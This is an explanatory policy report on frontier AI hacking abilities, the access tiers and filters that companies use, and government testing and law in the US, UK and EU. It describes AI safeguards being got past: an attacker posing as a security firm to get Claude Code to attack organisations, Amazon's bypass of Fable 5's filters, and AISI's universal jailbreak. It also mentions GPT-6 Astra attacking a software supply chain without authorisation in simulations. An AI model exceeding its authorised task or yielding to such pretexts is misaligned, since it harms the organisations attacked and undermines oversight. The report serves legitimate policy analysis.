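OpenAI's framework lets it release a model rated Critical once the safeguards are good enough. Many of those safeguards control who can get what help from the model. Specialists call the ability to find flaws "dual use" because a defender who wants to fix a flaw and a criminal who wants to exploit it may send the same request. Even writing an exploit can be legitimate, since software makers use exploits to confirm that a flaw is serious. Training the ability out of a model would take it away from defenders as well as criminals.

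Attackers can also pose as defenders. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations. The group got Claude Code to cooperate partly by claiming to work for a security firm that was testing defences.

### Refusals, filters and identity checks

Besides training models to refuse harmful requests and filtering inputs and outputs, developers watch how each account behaves. An attack spread over many requests may look harmless one request at a time, so Anthropic keeps traffic to its strongest models for 30 days by default and looks for patterns of misuse. People who want fewer restrictions have to prove who they are and what they do. Companies usually open their strongest tools to a small group first.

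OpenAI's figures in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) separate the effects of two of these layers, the model's own refusals and the filters. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of requests for advanced hacking help with all its safeguards and 2.0% with the filters removed. GPT-5.6 Cyber, a version trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%. Sol's refusals therefore did nearly all the blocking in this test. Filters probably matter more when somebody has tricked the model into complying.

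Filters also stop honest users. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic explains that it deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless to reduce the chance of missing a dangerous one. When Claude Fable 5 launched, its filters intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Because attackers are rare, most of those sessions were likely honest. For example, if 100 of a service's million daily sessions came from attackers, a 4% rate would interrupt 40,000 sessions, at least 39,900 of them honest.

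### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April 2026. They had it search widely used software, and it found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

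Anthropic decided not to offer the model to the public. It explained in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that similar abilities would soon spread, possibly to people who would not use them safely, and that it still needed better safeguards to block the most dangerous outputs. Meanwhile, it would give the model to organisations whose software many others depend on, because a fix to Linux or Windows protects everyone who installs it.

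The launch partners were Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, the chip makers Nvidia and Broadcom, and the security and networking firms CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. In June it extended the project to about 150 more organisations, including power, water, healthcare and communications companies. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access.

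### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

By 22 May, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 400 of them, along with 1,600 less serious bugs. Outsiders can't check the total, because the partners keep most details secret until users have had time to install the fixes.

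Anthropic published more about its own search of over 1,000 open-source projects. The table covers flaws of high or critical severity.

| Stage reached by 22 May 2026 | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview rated the flaw high or critical | 6,202 |
| People had checked it | 1,752 |
| They found that it was real | 1,587 |
| They agreed that it was high or critical | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported it to the software's maintainers | 530 |
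| The maintainers had fixed it | 75 |

About nine in ten of the flaws that people checked were real, although the model often overstated how serious they were. Maintainers had fixed only 14% of the serious flaws reported to them. The reported flaws include some that Anthropic passed on unchecked at the maintainers' request.

Anthropic gave several reasons. The industry's custom is to allow 90 days before publishing a flaw, and most of that time was still left. Some maintainers also fix flaws without announcing it. But Anthropic accepted that there was also a real problem, because many maintainers are volunteers who were already overloaded with poor AI-written bug reports. They took two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw, and some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Companies that used an ordinary model, Claude Opus 4.7, on their own code could make changes without waiting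 for a volunteer, and they fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without releasing details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unfixed flaws, since they would help attackers. It also published digital fingerprints of many findings, so that others can later confirm it had them in April. Neither point explains why the public can't see more about the partners' 10,000 findings, such as how many the partners have fixed.

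### One model, two products

In its May update, Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of a model like Mythos Preview. Eighteen days later, on 9 June, it launched a model of that kind under two names, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic released Fable to the public with filters that send requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, as well as suspected distillation attempts, to the older Claude Opus 4.8. It gave Glasswing members Mythos, which does not have the cyber filters.

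Anthropic had been improving the filters for months and had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them in the month before the launch. That may explain the change, but it was still very fast. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All, Anthropic Announces* reported that some security experts doubted the filters were sufficient.

Amazon's researchers soon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several flaws and, for one of them, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit it. On 12 June the US government responded by imposing export controls on both models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable returned on 1 July with a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also rejects harmless programming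 tasks more often, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

Anthropic then gave the same exploit task to eight weaker models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could do it. This suggests that the filter's failure gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere.

Later versions have followed the same pattern, up to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. The price of Mythos has also fallen, from $25 per million input tokens for Mythos Preview to $8 for Mythos 5.2. Since October, organisations have been able to apply for access to Mythos through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has three tiers. Glasswing members move to the highest tier.

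### OpenAI's Trusted Access

OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. In April it added levels of verification and a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, for the highest level. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic, which was giving Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations. The two companies' rules have since become similar. OpenAI now calls its programme Daybreak and has two tiers, Blue and Red.

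| Tier | Who can apply | What members can do with fewer refusals | Main conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Analyse malware, respond to attacks, check flaws and fixes | Individuals need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Develop exploits and attack systems with the owner's permission, using specialised cyber models | Stronger checks, and separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber |
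| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Much the same work as Daybreak Blue | An identity check; Anthropic aims to decide in two days |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Much the same work as Daybreak Red | Background checks and proof of expertise; up to 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | Test critical systems such as power grids and bank transfer networks | A review with the US government; up to 25 users |

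Approval doesn't remove every restriction. OpenAI lets members test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test. Anthropic bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data in every tier. OpenAI also keeps the standard safeguards on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra for Blue members. In September it planned to give them Astra's advanced cyber functions after a trial with a small group, and it is still working on this.

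### Do the restrictions hold?

Skilled testers usually get past a model's safeguards, given enough time. AISI developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, and it worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. AISI has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested, though finding a universal jailbreak now takes longer, according to the UK government announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

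Fable 5 did better before its launch. Bug bounty participants spent more than 1,000 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak, and an outside firm that tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques didn't get a harmful answer to any single request. But AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent all universal jailbreaks, and aims to make them so slow and costly that it can catch attackers before they use one widely. This could work against criminals who need to attack many victims cheaply, but is less likely to work against a state agency, which can put in the effort and may have only one target.

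The companies' own reports of misuse can't settle the question because they cover only the attackers who were caught. Anthropic caught the group that posed as a security firm, but only after the group had broken into a few of its targets.

Identity checks don't stop outsiders who use someone else's access, which is how a group reached Mythos Preview in April. Vetted accounts are also more attractive to thieves than ordinary ones, so companies have good reason to require physical security keys.

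Vetting users also doesn't control what the model does. In September, AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra attacked the software supply chain without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI's tests had found Astra much better than its predecessor at staying within its authorised task. Both results may be right, because the tests covered different situations. Still, an honest customer using the model with reduced safeguards could cause an attack by accident. OpenAI advises Daybreak members to run such work in a sandbox and have another system review risky actions before the model takes them.

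### Who gets left out

Selective access lets AI companies influence which security firms succeed. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that security firms used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, but now also compete on access to models. OpenAI lets companies such as CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks build its cyber models into their products, while a new competitor may have to wait for access. Anthropic gives Red Team Access to a small testing firm without a recognised credential only if the firm has a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work for a client. Individuals can't apply for that tier or for Daybreak Red.

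Researchers with legitimate aims also complain about refusals. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, found that Fable 5 passed routine defensive tasks to the weaker model, according to a report on longform.social. Approved users had this problem too. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered only to vetted defenders, completed 57.3% of the advanced requests in OpenAI's test. After researchers complained, OpenAI trained the model's successor to refuse less.

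It made sense to begin with the largest software makers because their fixes reach the most people, but that argument weakens over time, since small firms and hospitals need to defend themselves too. In August, Anthropic announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* that it would build Mythos 5 into security tools that such organisations already use. It also offered $35 million in credits for open-source security. Building the model into existing tools helps people who would never apply for access themselves, but it also sends more business to established security vendors.

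### Open-weight models and the value of a delay

Access rules don't work on open-weight models, because there is no account for the developer to check or close. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries*, Anthropic said in June that it expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within six to 12 months, and warned that those companies might release them without safeguards.

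The first half of that period is over. AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a newer model in the Kimi series, and found that it still trailed the leading closed American models in cyber ability. But an attacker doesn't need the best model to exploit an easy flaw. Closed models caught up sooner. GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview in AISI's attack tests, and OpenAI offered it to the public.

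The companies reply that a temporary restriction is still useful because it gives defenders time. OpenAI describes a "narrowing window" to prepare, and Anthropic wants the most important defenders to have a head start. A delay of six to 12 months covers two to four of the industry's 90-day disclosure periods, so a well-staffed software maker could fix many flaws in that time. Mozilla, for example, fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview.

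The delay helps less with software that depends on a few volunteers, and with devices whose owners rarely install updates. Finding flaws faster than people can fix them also creates a new risk, because somebody has to store the list of unfixed flaws. In May, Anthropic knew of 827 confirmed serious flaws that it had not yet reported to the people who could fix them.

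## Do governments test models before release, and is it voluntary?

The American and British governments both test frontier models before release, but developers provide the models voluntarily. Governments benefit from a head start as much as software makers do, because they also run old systems that a new model might break into. The institutes that do the testing, CAISI in the US and AISI in the UK, can't order a developer to supply a model or block a release because of what they find. However, the US government has other ways to pressure a company, and it has used them.

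### What the testers do with an early model

CAISI, a small centre within NIST, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. The agreements cover tests before release, assessments afterwards and other research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had made agreements in August 2024, and that CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

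Developers frequently give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. Specialists from other parts of government can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts on AI and national security. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings. This gives CAISI an advantage over private testing companies, since officials may know about weaknesses and attack methods that they can't share with those companies.

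By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that developers still hadn't released. The count appears to include tests done after release, and NIST doesn't give a breakdown, so it is unclear how often CAISI tested a model early enough to influence its launch.

AISI does similar work in the UK, running models on cyber ranges and trying to get past their safeguards. Its tests of GPT-5.5 led OpenAI to strengthen that model's safeguards, although AISI couldn't check the final version. When a developer supplies a model just before launch, testers have little time to find problems and even less to check the fixes.

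Neither agency passes or fails models, so a government test doesn't mean that the government approved the model. According to NIST, CAISI's agreements are for sharing information, encouraging voluntary improvements and helping the government understand what AI can do.

### The order of June 2026

On his first day back in office, President Trump cancelled his predecessor's order on AI, which had asked developers to carry out safety evaluations. By May 2026, the White House was negotiating with the leading developers over early access to their models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Trump postponed a first version of an order that month and signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Between the two versions, the period for voluntary review fell from 90 days to 30, a change Politico called a victory for the industry, according to Semafor's *Trump signs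 AI order after delay* (2026).

The order, which the Federal Register printed as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a process with these steps:

1. Officials develop a classified set of benchmarks for the advanced cyber abilities of AI models.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and the defence of secret networks, determines how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director consults several other officials first.
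3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners.

Under the order, the 30 days come before a model's limited release. If a developer planned to give a model to 50 software companies on 31 July, the government's access could begin on 1 July. The order doesn't set any interval between that limited release and a public one, though news reports often describe the 30 days as a review before public release (e.g. Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

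This sequence makes sense for a government that wants to protect its own networks first, and the order also directs federal agencies to strengthen their defences. But a full 30-day review would make outside defenders, such as the members of Project Glasswing, wait another month to start looking for flaws. The order also creates a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and decide which to fix first. That could help with the backlog that Glasswing exposed, if people have time to write the fixes.

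The order has large gaps. It covers only cyber abilities, so a model that was dangerous in other ways would not qualify. It sets a maximum of thirty days but no minimum. Officials can share their assessment with the developer "as appropriate", but the order doesn't specify what either should do if the model is dangerous. It also gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners, as the law firm A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* points out. Early access is commercially valuable, so the lack of criteria gives officials a good deal of influence over which companies benefit.

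The order doesn't name CAISI either, although a month earlier NIST had described CAISI as the industry's main government contact for testing. The Commerce Department takes part only as one of the bodies that other agencies consult. A department spokesperson declined to answer questions about this, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*.

The last clause of the order's section on testing makes testing voluntary. Under that clause, nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits only what officials can do under that section. Congress could still pass a licensing law, and the order separately preserves agencies' existing powers. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used one of those powers, export controls, against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

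### A framework the public can't read

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the voluntary framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, officials went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and others. The companies at the meeting agreed to the framework, which the administration doesn't plan to publish.

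Outsiders know about the framework mostly through unnamed sources. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it covers closed models that are state of the art and present a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that neither "state of the art" nor "national security risk" was clearly defined. Officials from several agencies review the models, which the government wants as close to launch-ready as possible.

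Results from testing a nearly finished model will apply to the product that customers get, which isn't always true of tests on an early version. But by then the developer has probably announced a date and lined up customers, so a serious problem is harder to fix. The company's staff may also have been using the model for weeks before the test.

During the review, the model reportedly sits in a high-security environment that logs access, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan takes this to mean the developer's employees, in which case the framework would restrict internal deployment, which most proposals for government oversight have neglected. The phrase could also refer to government employees, and outsiders can't tell which is meant without the text.

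Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. There is a good argument for keeping the benchmarks classified, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model on them, and some of the tests may reveal what American agencies know about attacking networks. But publishing the definition of a covered model, the length of the review and the list of agencies involved would tell an attacker very little, and would let smaller companies find out whether the rules apply to them.

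Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework. Some smaller developers and companies that release open-weight models worry that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval. Others have noted that the exclusion could help companies trying to catch up, since they would face fewer obstacles. Both effects are possible, and the first depends on whether closed developers advertise their reviews as a mark of quality.

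The exclusion is hard to defend on security grounds, because nobody can recall an open-weight model, so testing before release is most valuable for them. A voluntary American scheme was never likely to include Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, whose models most worry the US government. CAISI and AISI can test those models once they are public, as they did with Kimi K3, but by then attackers can get them too, and a bad result can only serve as a warning to defenders.

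### The request to keep models from British testers

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico reported the request on 24 September, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day, according to The Next Web's *White House asks OpenAI and Anthropic to hold AI models* (2026). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, and was meant to ensure that American systems were secure before partners received the models. A senior official told Politico that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model".

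Anthropic had already kept Claude Mythos 5.1 from AISI. When announcing the model, Anthropic offered it only to a group of US organisations and said it was working with the government to extend access at home and abroad. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute didn't have the model. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites reports that AISI wasn't going to get those models either.

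The British government could do little about this. AISI is well funded and widely respected, but developers had always let it test their models voluntarily, so the UK had no right to insist when they stopped. The developers are American, and a request from the US government mattered more to them than their understanding with the UK.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had lifted the restriction and that American developers could again give AISI early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). AISI's December results on Zero Energy suggest that at least OpenAI is still cooperating. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra, a model from November, with its safeguards off, which normally requires the developer's help.

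There was a case for the American request, because every additional organisation that holds an early model is another place from which someone could steal or misuse it, and AISI had let agents reach real people during its own tests in July. But a second tester can catch things the first one misses, as AISI's simulations of supply-chain attacks by GPT-6 Astra showed. Testing in both countries at the same time would have given the US its information and kept the British check.

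### The accord of 29 September

Five days after the report about AISI, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his preferred term for AI) with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The White House's later statement lists SpaceX in place of xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of controls and audits. The accord didn't include any dates, but the companies agreed on dates on 3 December with the administration's AI task force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton.

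| Layer | What each company should do | Date agreed in December |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment in training and use; make sure they don't hack systems in unintended ways | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal checks | Have a team confirm that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
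| Outside audit | Have an independent auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board oversight | Have an independent committee of directors receive the reports and make sure problems get fixed | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

The dates come from a White House statement quoted in Reuters' *Trump administration officials meet with signers of AI accord* (2026) and from Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire one on 31 December and still have no finished audit a year later. Faisal also points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (2026) that there are no penalties for missing a date.

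The accord doesn't commit anyone to letting the government test a model before release. The auditor's job is to check whether a company's controls work as intended, so a company could get a clean audit and then release a model that is very good at hacking. The companies that signed the accord also differ from those that have agreements with CAISI. Microsoft has an agreement with CAISI but didn't sign the accord, while Meta and Nvidia signed but weren't among the five developers whose agreements CAISI had announced by May.

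Still, some of the promises would change how companies work. The second layer is close to internal auditing, which most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded lacked. The promise about unintended hacking is a direct response to the summer's break-ins. The change may be smaller for OpenAI, since it already has a board safety committee and announced its embedded outside assessors in November.

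The outside audit could be the most or least useful layer, depending on who does it, and each company hires its own auditor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* argues that safety claims for AI systems rest entirely on tests by the companies or by assessors they choose. "Entirely" is too strong, given the work of CAISI and AISI, but the criticism fits the accord well. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but those auditors work to common standards and can lose their licences for bad work. AI auditors don't yet have comparable standards or licensing.

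Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it but called it only "a start". The text leaves open the possibility that the measures will eventually become law. On 9 October the task force went further and said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, but it is unclear how the task force could compel a developer that refused.

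### Can a company say no?

All of these arrangements are formally voluntary, but several events this year suggest that large American developers expect trouble if they decline.

In May, sources at the leading companies told Axios that the companies were cooperating with the White House and saw a need to work with the government to avoid "more draconian steps". In June, the export controls led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which showed the companies what such a step could look like. According to Forlini, the government then worked closely with OpenAI before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before releasing it later that month. All of this happened before the voluntary framework was finished.

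The September request is further evidence, because Anthropic appears to have complied even though the request had no obvious legal force and complying kept its model from a tester it had worked with for years. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for up to 30 days of government access. A company that follows this advice has started to treat the review as a normal part of a launch.

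In none of these cases did a company suffer for refusing a test. The export controls were a response to a weakness that Amazon found in Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic had not refused testing. Companies also have their own reasons to cooperate. The sources who spoke to Axios wanted to get defensive tools to security teams sooner, and a developer would rather learn about a dangerous flaw from CAISI than after a criminal exploits it. Developers sometimes hold models back themselves, as OpenAI did when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests.

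Testing is probably best described as voluntary in law but risky for a large American developer to refuse. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, calls it a "de facto licensing regime" that officials are building "behind closed doors". He is right about the pressure, but a licensing system normally has published criteria and a decision that the applicant can challenge. Here a company can't look up what it has to do, and the public can't be sure that anyone tested a particular model. Lori Trahan, a member of Congress who supports a bill to give oversight a legal basis, wants the work in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

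Informal pressure is also easy to reverse. Officials asked the companies to withhold models from AISI and dropped the request within weeks, without a vote or a published decision either time. This reversal was good for safety testing, but a future administration could lose interest in early access just as quickly.

### Who directs CAISI?

Government tests are useful partly because the testers don't profit from a release. That advantage shrinks if they answer to politicians who want a particular result.

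In about April 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage CAISI: Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information. Cairncross's office asked developers to keep their models from AISI.

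In November the Associated Press reported that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, carried by PBS News as *AP sources* (2026), described CAISI as an independent division of the Commerce Department. The centre had no permanent leader, six months after its then director, Chris Fall, announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

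The administration has a practical reason for closer control. A White House official cited coordination problems, which is plausible because the June order divides the work among the NSA, the Treasury, Homeland Security and several others. Testers who work near the president may also find it easier to get officials to act on a warning.

But the White House isn't a neutral judge of these companies. Greg Brockman, who signed the accord for OpenAI, and his wife gave $25 million to a Trump-aligned political committee in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Basu calls Amodei a "bogeyman" for Trump's supporters. Officials could be tempted to go easy on one company or delay another. The reporting line makes results harder to trust when outsiders can't see the evidence, though it doesn't prove that anyone has changed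 a result.

CAISI could answer much of this suspicion by publishing its methods and general findings. It could do so without revealing anything classified, as AISI does when it describes a cyber range and how far each model got. As long as CAISI publishes nothing, AISI's reports are probably the best government evidence the public has about new American models. AISI gets early access to those models only if the developers and, in practice, the US government allow it.

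## Where does the law require security testing before release?

Testing by CAISI and AISI is voluntary, but some developers now also have legal duties. A law can require a developer to publish a safety policy, test a model, report to the authorities, or get approval before release, and a developer may have only one of these duties.

The EU's AI Act has the clearest testing requirement. California, New York and Illinois mostly require large developers to publish their own policies, follow them and report. China comes closest to requiring approval, but its checks mostly cover what a chatbot may say. Neither the US Congress nor the British Parliament has passed a law that makes developers test frontier models before release.

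### The European duty to test

The EU's AI Act has a class called "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", for models capable enough to do serious harm across the European market. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The American state laws start at ten times that amount, so the EU's rules cover more models.

The EU AI Act's *Article 55* lists what the provider of such a model must do:

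- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (attacking the model to find its weaknesses), and document the tests
- assess and reduce the systemic risks
- report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models
- give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate protection against cyberattacks

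Article 55 doesn't specify when the testing has to happen, but the Act's preamble states that providers should evaluate a model "in particular prior to its first placing on the market" (European Commission, *Recital 114*). A recital helps courts interpret a law but doesn't create a duty by itself. Still, a provider that sold a model before testing it would struggle to show that it had complied, because these duties apply from the first day of sale.

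The Act sets no pass mark for the tests, and "adequate" protection could mean almost any of RAND's security levels. A provider whose model is very good at hacking can still sell it after reducing the risk, and the provider is the first to judge whether it has done enough.

### What the code of practice adds

Much of the missing detail is in a voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Under the code's safety and security chapter, every signatory must examine four risks, including the risk that a model helps with cyberattacks. Signatories promise to use independent outside testers, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. They also promise to report on the model to the AI Office by the time it goes on sale.

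Signatories must state which attackers their security is meant to withstand. These must include insiders and non-state outside groups, roughly the range that RAND's SL3 covers. Signatories also promise to proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable by criteria they set themselves.

By August 2025 the signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Article 55 still applies to Meta, so it has to test its models and show the AI Office how it complies.

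The weak point is that the AI Office relies on what companies tell it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. They complain that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations, and want the EU to be able to verify claims about test results and computing power. They seem right about cyber tests in particular, because the results depend so much on how the company ran them.

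### The first use of the Commission's powers

Providers have had these duties since August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

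On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that in extreme cases the Commission could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission had not publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents before. A recall could take a hosted model off the European market, but it could not remove copies of an open-weight model that had already been downloaded.

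So far the Commission has asked providers for information. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests, but dates them to 1 September.

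OpenAI and Anthropic have faced closer questioning because their agents broke into other organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the AI Office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and asked about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. In November, according to Uuk, the Commission followed up by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

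By 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Formal investigations could open this month, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI has released several models in those four months, though that is a short time for a regulator with new powers.

### A second EU law, for products

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers will have to sell products without known exploitable flaws, test their security regularly and supply updates. Most manufacturers can assess their own products, but some sensitive kinds of product need an outside assessor. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and a fuller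 notice within 72 hours.

This law would probably apply to a programming agent that customers install on their own computers, but is less likely to apply to a model that people only use through a website. It protects the product's users and doesn't cover how well a model can hack someone else, so it complements Article 55 but can't replace it.

### California holds companies to their own policies

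The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has been in effect since January 2026. It covers developers that have used, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, counting later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply to "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A start-up that trains such a model but has little revenue must publish some basic facts about each release and report serious incidents, but it doesn't need a safety framework.

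California requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework describing how it "approaches" ten subjects, including capability thresholds, the use of outside assessors, the protection of unreleased weights and the risks of using models internally. The law doesn't prescribe any test. California can fine a company that skips a cyber range test it promised to run before every release, but a company that promised only to "consider" such a test might be able to skip it lawfully.

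A large developer must also publish a report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outsiders took part. A system card can serve as the report. The company may publish on launch day, so the law doesn't give anyone time to object.

"Deploying" means making a model available to a third party for use. Lending a model to evaluators doesn't count, so a developer can send an early version to CAISI without publishing anything. A limited release like Project Glasswing's probably counts, because the partners used the model for their own work.

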